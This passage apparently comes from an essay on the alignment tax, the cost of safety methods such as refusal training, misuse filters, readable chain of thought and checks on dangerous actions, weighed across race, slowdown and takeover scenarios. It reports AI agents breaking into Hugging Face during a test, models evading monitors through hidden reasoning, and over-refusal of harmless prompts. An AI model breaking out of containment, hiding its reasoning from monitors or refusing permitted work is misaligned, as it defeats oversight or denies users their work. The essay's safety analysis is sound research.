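Another reader replied that most training eventually stops producing gains. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved quickly at first and then levelled off. The first reader answered that this is true of a single model but not of a series of larger ones, since GPT-3 cost more to train than GPT-2 and was much better.

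A third argument in the discussion was that developers pay for training once, while poor performance affects them every time they use the AI. Suppose one alignment method adds $200 million to the cost of training, and another adds 20% to running costs of $1 billion a year. The added costs are equal after one year, but after five years the second method has added $1 billion, five times as much as the first.

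A product can also lose customers for as long as alignment measures reduce its performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike recalls that OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. These safeguards made DALL·E 2 harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Both competitors became more widely used, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

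The first reader replied that the distinction still disappears if more training can achieve any level of performance, since a developer could then remove the recurring loss by training more once. That is true, but several of the eleven proposals have limits that training can't remove. A larger predictor wouldn't enable people to make decisions every second, and STEM AI can't learn to manage staff without learning about people. The two criteria are therefore worth keeping separate, particularly because a one-time delay matters most in a contest for decisive control, while a recurring loss matters most in permanent competition.

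### Kokotajlo's ratings and Christiano's reply

Two months before Hubinger's paper appeared, Kokotajlo rated three approaches on performance, cost and date. He called the ratings "mere hot takes", meant to show how the three terms could be used.

| Approach | Performance | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning: training AI to have human values | Very competitive | Fairly competitive | Not very competitive |
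| Iterated amplification: training AI to imitate people, then scaling it up | Less competitive | Less competitive | Fairly competitive |
| Impact regularisation: making AI avoid large effects on the world | Good for some purposes, poor for others | Competitive | Fairly competitive |

Under these ratings, different proposals suit different scenarios. Value learning suits a gradual economic takeover, because developers have decades to get it right and the finished AI is nearly as cheap and capable as an unaligned one. Iterated amplification suits FOOM, where the AI only has to be capable enough to start the takeoff and its extra cost matters little.

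Christiano, who invented iterated amplification, disagreed about how much computing power it needs and how well it performs. He argued that his target of a 10% overhead might be possible if judging the AI's work takes little computing power compared with training the AI to do it. For example, if judging an attempt takes as much computing power as making it, and developers judge one attempt in ten, they add 10% to the computing power used in training. If they judge every attempt and each judgement takes ten times as much computing power as the attempt, they add 1,000%.

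Christiano thought the AI might need judgements on only a minority of attempts, because much of what it learns is about how its environment works. He gave no date, since it depends on how quickly researchers work out the method. Kokotajlo welcomed the correction, but the disagreement was partly about whether to rate a method's goal or its current form. Christiano conceded that the best version at the time would be neither competitive nor able to keep more capable AI aligned.

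Another participant doubted that amplified AI would perform badly, since it should be able to do anything useful a person could do with a lot of time. Kokotajlo replied that such an AI would be well short of superintelligence, but would be enough if people used it to solve alignment and build something better. The other participant thought that trillions of safe systems at that level would probably put humanity out of danger even if they never improved. Both arguments depend on what rivals do. In a race, the leader has to stay ahead until the better system is ready. In permanent competition, the trillions of safe systems may share the world with more capable unaligned ones.

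### What has changed since 2020

Hubinger treated it as an open question whether powerful AI would need reinforcement learning or whether imitation would be enough. Leading developers now use both, first training a model to predict text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on new problems from below 67% to 77.3%. A developer that refused to use reinforcement learning would give up such gains, so pure imitation looks less competitive than it did in 2020. Recursive reward modelling, debate and the hybrids look more practical because they add to a kind of training that rivals already use.

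The shortage of human feedback is also less of an obstacle than Hubinger expected. Kenton and colleagues think developers could naturally use each generation of AI to judge the next. This would help a company in a race, because it already owns the earlier model and doesn't have to recruit thousands of judges. However, some of the work this saves now goes into making sure that the new model isn't fooling the old one. Success at self-play in games is an incomplete guide here, because the rules of Go remain reliable as the players improve, while an AI judge may become less reliable as the model it judges improves.

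STEM AI has lost some of its appeal. In 2020, nobody knew whether machine learning would advance faster in science or in language. General language models have since become strong at mathematics, including the one that Kenton and colleagues trained on competition-style problems. An AI that learned nothing about people would have to do without most of the text these models learn from. It could still be useful in some sciences, because specialised systems can predict how proteins fold without understanding people. One of Hubinger's readers therefore went too far, as a general rule, in suspecting that useful science requires a human perspective and that a STEM AI would either understand people or be bad at science. But a rival that trains on everything now has a clear advantage in mathematics too.

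General AI is also plainly feasible now, which answers half of Hubinger's question about narrow reward modelling. Whether people need general AI, the other half, still depends on the success story. Companies that want one system for many kinds of work will choose a general model, while governments that have agreed to hold back general AI might accept a collection of narrow ones.

For microscope AI, the success of language models has removed most of the doubt about whether a powerful predictor can be trained, but it has also raised the standard for performance. In 2020, people who had learned from a model would usually have been competing with people who hadn't. Now they may be competing with AI agents that do the work themselves, so a company that relies on microscope AI has to make decisions that are better by enough to justify the extra time they take.

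## What present safety methods cost in performance, money and time

Hubinger did not quantify the costs of the eleven proposals. Researchers have since measured the costs of some simpler safety methods, mostly ones that developers already use, and the results range from a large loss to a clear gain.

### When the aligned model is the better product

The clearest and oldest performance gain appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of answer they ranked highly. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time to those of a GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.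 InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%).

The alignment tax was negative for these users because the aligned model was the better product. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suspects that most of OpenAI's customers would have chosen InstructGPT even if the company had used a lot of extra compute on the plain model's answers.

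OpenAI only partly recovered the test scores that InstructGPT had lost. The revised model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but it still scored lower on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's higher estimate covers the whole project.

Every success story, including the contender's, can bear a cost like that. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT to do what users ask, which is also what customers pay for. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A negative tax is less likely for precautions that customers never requested, such as refusing a task or waiting for a reviewer.

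### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) found a far larger loss of performance in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The study started with s1.1-32B, an ordinary language model that other researchers had trained on worked examples of reasoning. That training had raised the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

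Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses. When every response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its reasoning score fell to 32.5%, lower than before it was trained to reason. When the responses included long reasoning before the refusal, the score fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of harmful questions. Each run took 15 minutes or less on eight H200 chips, so the development tax was trivial and nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

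The longer responses didn't always make a model safer. They lowered another reasoning model's score on a science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the rate of harmful answers from that model, LIMO-32B, rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Much of the loss seems to come from the style of the training examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that the safe responses usually come from another model, so a model trained on them picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning. They had a smaller version of the model being trained reword each response before training. Training on the original short refusals cut the model's reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded ones cut it only to 48.7% and made the model nearly as safe.

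Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came close to removing the loss altogether in a different family of models. At each step of training, they calculate two adjustments to the model's parameters: g_s, which would make it safer, and g_r, which would make it reason better. If the two conflict, they replace the safety adjustment with

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part that works against reasoning. Suppose reasoning improves when one parameter goes up by 1, so g_r is (1, 0), and the safety adjustment would lower that parameter by 1 and raise another by 2, so g_s is (−1, 2). The corrected adjustment is (0, 2). It leaves the first parameter alone and still raises the second. This protects reasoning exactly only when the steps are very small, so some damage can still build up.

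| Training | Average score on reasoning and knowledge tests | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 63.4% → 32.5% | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, reasoned refusals | 63.4% → 56.3% | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 57.8% → 18.5% | Safe responses: 38.3% → 99.5% |
| Xie and colleagues, the same refusals reworded | 57.8% → 48.7% | Safe responses: 38.3% → 96.3% |
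| Sun and colleagues, model with 7 billion parameters | 65.5% → 64.8% | Average safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 |

The three papers use different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last average also doesn't show that the score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

Wrongful refusal is a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues tested the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Safety training raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced it to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The reasoning score of 64.8% appears to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety score reported with it matches that version's. The version with extra training may therefore have a different reasoning score.

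A contender could not stay competitive after losing 30 points on reasoning, and even the wrongful refusals might drive away customers in fields such as medicine and security, where harmless questions often sound dangerous. A developer in a race can avoid much of this loss, because a research assistant that only its own staff use has less need to refuse requests. The same is true of a pivotal tool with a few trusted users. In a slowdown, governments could impose the loss on everyone, though this would achieve little if a better training method removes most of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

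### Filters against misuse

Refusal training and the filters that developers place around a model mainly protect against people who misuse AI. A model that won't explain how to make a bomb could still have aims of its own, so experiments on these methods measure only a small part of the performance, money and time developers might have to give up to align AI well enough to prevent a takeover.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and other weapons. In a test with artificial attacks, these filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, equivalent to a lag of about a month at recent rates of progress, and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design that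 uses less compute, in which a simple filter checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. This design refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs a fortieth of the compute of a filter that examines every exchange in full.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. An honest user who triggers them still gets an answer, but a worse one. If most of these requests concern one field, such as computer security, the average loss in performance could be tiny, yet companies in that field would have good reason to switch to a rival.

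The 2025 version of the filters exceeded Christiano's 10% target for overhead, but all four stories can accommodate the newer version's overhead. Filters are most valuable in the contender story, where almost anyone can use powerful AI, but they don't stop people from misusing an open model that has no filter.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reading a model's chain of thought is more relevant to takeover, because it may reveal that the model is planning something its developers don't want. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a second AI can predict such behaviour from what the model writes. OpenAI trained a series of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of 100 and compared them at equal levels of ability.

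An OpenAI study found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, this approach uses more compute per answer and usually makes the model slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The study doesn't give an overall figure for the tax or account for the extra time that longer reasoning takes, which could matter more than the compute to a developer with a short lead.

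The tax will probably rise. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. A developer that wants readable reasoning may therefore have to give up some of the improvements its rivals use.

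OpenAI has already faced that choice. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that GPT-6 Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes each piece of text. A model that uses each of its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, but need less memory and cost less to run. However, such a model writes down less of its reasoning, and OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a substantial fall in monitorability.

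OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So the loss so far may be modest, but if a little looping makes a model cheaper and more capable, developers have a reason to try more. OpenAI adopted the design even though it had described reading the chain of thought as possibly one of the few effective ways to supervise superhuman AI.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had been pressing for the whole industry to commit to keeping AI models' reasoning readable. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Their proposal makes sense whatever the reason for the dismissals, because most of the competitive disadvantage of keeping reasoning readable would disappear if all the leading companies committed to it.

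Cheaper remedies may also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that restored much of the readability of models' reasoning where it had been lost, and improved it where it hadn't. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studies training that shortens the chain of thought to save money. After this training, a monitor could usually still tell when something had influenced the model's answer, but the reasoning became a worse guide to how the model would answer related questions. Where monitoring did get worse, the decline was larger when training had shortened the reasoning more.

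Developers could easily accept the monitorability tax during a slowdown, since an agreement could forbid unreadable designs, and Kokotajlo considers even a tenfold cost acceptable under Plan A. In a race, a leader could accept a small tax for a few months, but a contender would have to accept it for as long as unreadable designs performed better, and the performance gap might keep growing. For a decisive system, the tax matters only until the system has done its work, but this is also when its developers most need to know what it is planning.

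Safety work also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed longer to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow down releases. It doesn't give the length of the delay. In a race, a company can accept such delays without falling behind only while its lead lasts, or if its rivals adopt similar requirements.

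### Two agendas that accept a large cost

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without acting or pursuing goals. One part would develop theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by how probable they are. Considering many theories should make the AI less overconfident, but it takes more computation than settling on one.

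With Scientist AI, as with microscope AI, someone else has to act on the answers, but people could ask Scientist AI questions instead of studying its internals. It could help a leading developer with alignment research, and it would be very useful in a slowdown that banned autonomous agents. It couldn't run a business, as a contender would have to, or carry out a decisive act.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. This would let an agent compete in many more markets, but the developer would have to run two systems. If checking an action took as much compute as choosing it, the overhead would be 100%, the same as the example system's. The guardrail would also have to predict the consequences of the agent's plans,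 so a weak one that used little compute might miss the most dangerous plans.

The delay could be the greater problem. The paper sets out a research programme, while companies already sell capable agents. In a race, the leader would need a working Scientist AI before its competitors caught up.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, permits AI agents but limits what they may do to complete a task. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so its effects on performance, expense and development time are unknown.

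Obeying rules probably lowers a model's success rate more on longer tasks. Suppose that each hour of work carries a 1% chance of an obstacle that the model can get past only by breaking a rule. A model that always obeys the rules would fail about 1% of one-hour tasks but 24% of 27-hour tasks, since 1 − 0.99²⁷ is about 0.24. More compute wouldn't help, because the rule would still apply on the next attempt. If the model could ask a person for permission, some of these failures would become delays.

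The code could also make a model more attractive. A bank doesn't want an agent that finishes its work by disabling the bank's security, and OpenAI would have been better off if its agents had accepted a lower score instead of breaking into Hugging Face. So a contender could follow the code and still compete where courts and customers punish broken rules, but it would do worse against rivals that nobody can hold responsible.

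In a slowdown or a company's own research, failed tasks are mostly an inconvenience, and people can change a rule that proves too strict. The code is incompatible with a sovereign because a sovereign could not stay in control if people could shut it down. The code suits a pivotal tool better, as long as the decisive act doesn't break the rules set by the tool's users.

### A tax that changes with capability

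These losses of performance, money and time are too different to add up to one figure, and all the measurements come from AI far less capable than the systems in the success stories. Even for a single technology, the burden of safety can change as the technology becomes more powerful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the alignment tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, which is another reason not to treat it as a fixed percentage.

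The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore proposes a safety tax function, which gives the tax at each level of capability:

tax(C) = S(C) / C

Here C is the total investment in making the technology more capable, and S(C) is the total safety investment needed to keep it safe at that level. The result is a share of cumulative spending, so it isn't directly comparable with Leike's measure of extra compute per answer.

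Some safety problems have a lasting solution, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, which engineers can now apply at trivial cost. Like Christiano's fixed alignment cost, the tax on such a technology shrinks as total investment grows. Computer security, however, needs continual work because new systems give attackers new ways in. Many technologies probably combine the two patterns, with a tax that peaks while people solve the main problem and is lower afterwards.

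The function also depends on how much risk people accept, since halving the risk of a catastrophe may take much more work. Nobody knows how hard the problem is for AI, so the estimates for different levels of risk differ widely.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He argues that AI only about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power, because it needs enormous amounts of compute and the companies that own the compute can watch for trouble. He expects researchers to know much more about alignment by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, and they may have found designs that are safe by construction and need little supervision.

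AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research. An AI can easily test whether a training method raises a benchmark score, but it is harder to test whether the method makes a model trustworthy. Safety research may also require a kind of philosophical judgement that AI acquires late. If AI instead sped up safety research more, it would lower the alignment tax. AI might also help governments and companies coordinate, which would let them accept a higher tax.

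Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about where the peak lies. The argument that the tax will be low at first looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, which was far from a takeover but suggests that companies can't count on noticing trouble in time. The tax may also never fall if each new kind of AI needs a new alignment method, as in Leike's example of taxes that compound from one generation to the next.

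If the burden of safety methods peaks at some level of AI capability, each story depends on a different part of the curve. A slowdown should last until people can get past the peak. Plan A would cap AI at the level of top human experts, just short of the peak, while alignment research continued. A leader in a race should save its lead for the peak instead of using it on today's models. That fits the plan of pausing once AI can take over research, though a lead of a few months may be too short to get past the peak.

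An AI that must keep competing has to survive the peak in the alignment tax and then bear whatever tax remains indefinitely. If the peak is brief, the long-run tax matters most, because a temporary loss of resources does less damage than slower growth every year. An AI that takes control has to be safe only up to the capability at which it does so, but Yudkowsky's argument implies that this may be well beyond human ability. If so, its developers would have to align it near the peak and could not wait for the tax to fall.

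### Concentrating the cost on dangerous actions

The tax can also vary from one action to the next, as in the proposal to reserve expensive AI agents for the most dangerous tasks. If a share p of actions costs k times as much as usual, total costs rise by

overhead = p × (k − 1)

If a safety method makes an action cost a hundred times as much but is used on only 0.1% of actions, it raises the total cost by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. A method that looks hopelessly uncompetitive would then narrowly meet Christiano's target. The developer could spend the extra money on repeated checks by several AIs, for example, or on a model built for transparency instead of speed.

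This assumes that all actions normally use the same amount of compute. Dangerous actions may use far more than average, particularly if they include training new AI systems. If the dangerous 0.1% of actions used 2% of the compute, multiplying their compute by 100 would nearly triple the total.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can tell which actions are dangerous. A filter that catches every dangerous action may also raise false alarms, and each of those would incur the hundredfold cost too.

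| Share of harmless actions that cause a false alarm | Total overhead |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 0.05% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 109% |
| 5% | 504% |

Anthropic's newer misuse filters refuse only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so an overhead of around 15% seems achievable. Their two-stage design concentrates costs, and OpenAI has tried something similar with follow-up questions, such as asking a model whether it did anything "sketchy". OpenAI found that the reasoning behind the replies made the model easier to monitor, and a developer pays for that reasoning only when an answer deserves a closer look.

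But requests for help with chemical weapons are easier to recognise than dangerous steps in an agent's work. A command to copy a file may be harmless in one project and part of a theft in another. A dangerous plan can also consist of steps that each look harmless. The table leaves out missed dangers, which may be worse than false alarms because the cheap system then acts without any of the expensive checks.

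Controlling access is sometimes better than judging each action. Companies usually give only a few employees access to the corporate bank account and make everyone else send a request. Similarly, a developer could give ordinary AI agents no means of changing a power grid's controls or starting a large training run, so they would have to ask a more expensive, carefully tested agent to do it. The developer then needs a list of dangerous powers, which is shorter and more stable than a list of dangerous actions.

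This works only if the ordinary agents can't get around the restrictions. OpenAI now says the Hugging Face attack showed that isolating the environment isn't enough on its own to contain the risk of a cybersecurity test. The company monitors its models in most settings, including whenever employees use one with access to tools, so nearly all of the work carries at least a basic cost.

The share of dangerous actions will probably also grow as AI becomes more capable. A weak model writing an ordinary program can do little harm, but a superhuman one might hide something undetectable in it. If each dangerous action took a hundred times the usual resources, a rise in their share from 0.1% to 1% would increase the overhead from 10% to 99%. Limiting the heaviest safeguards to dangerous actions therefore looks most practical for contenders at roughly today's level of capability, and least reliable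 near Cotton-Barratt's peak. In a slowdown, governments could reserve certain work for approved agents and impose the same overhead on everyone. The approach helps least with a decisive act, because nearly every important step in it is dangerous.

Concentration would help the example system with human approval, but less easily with compute. Its developer could ask for approval of only the most dangerous actions, but the system needs twice the compute for everything it does. To avoid using that extra compute on harmless work, the developer would have to give the work to a model that needs less. If that model were the unaligned rival, an unaligned AI would do 99.9% of the work.
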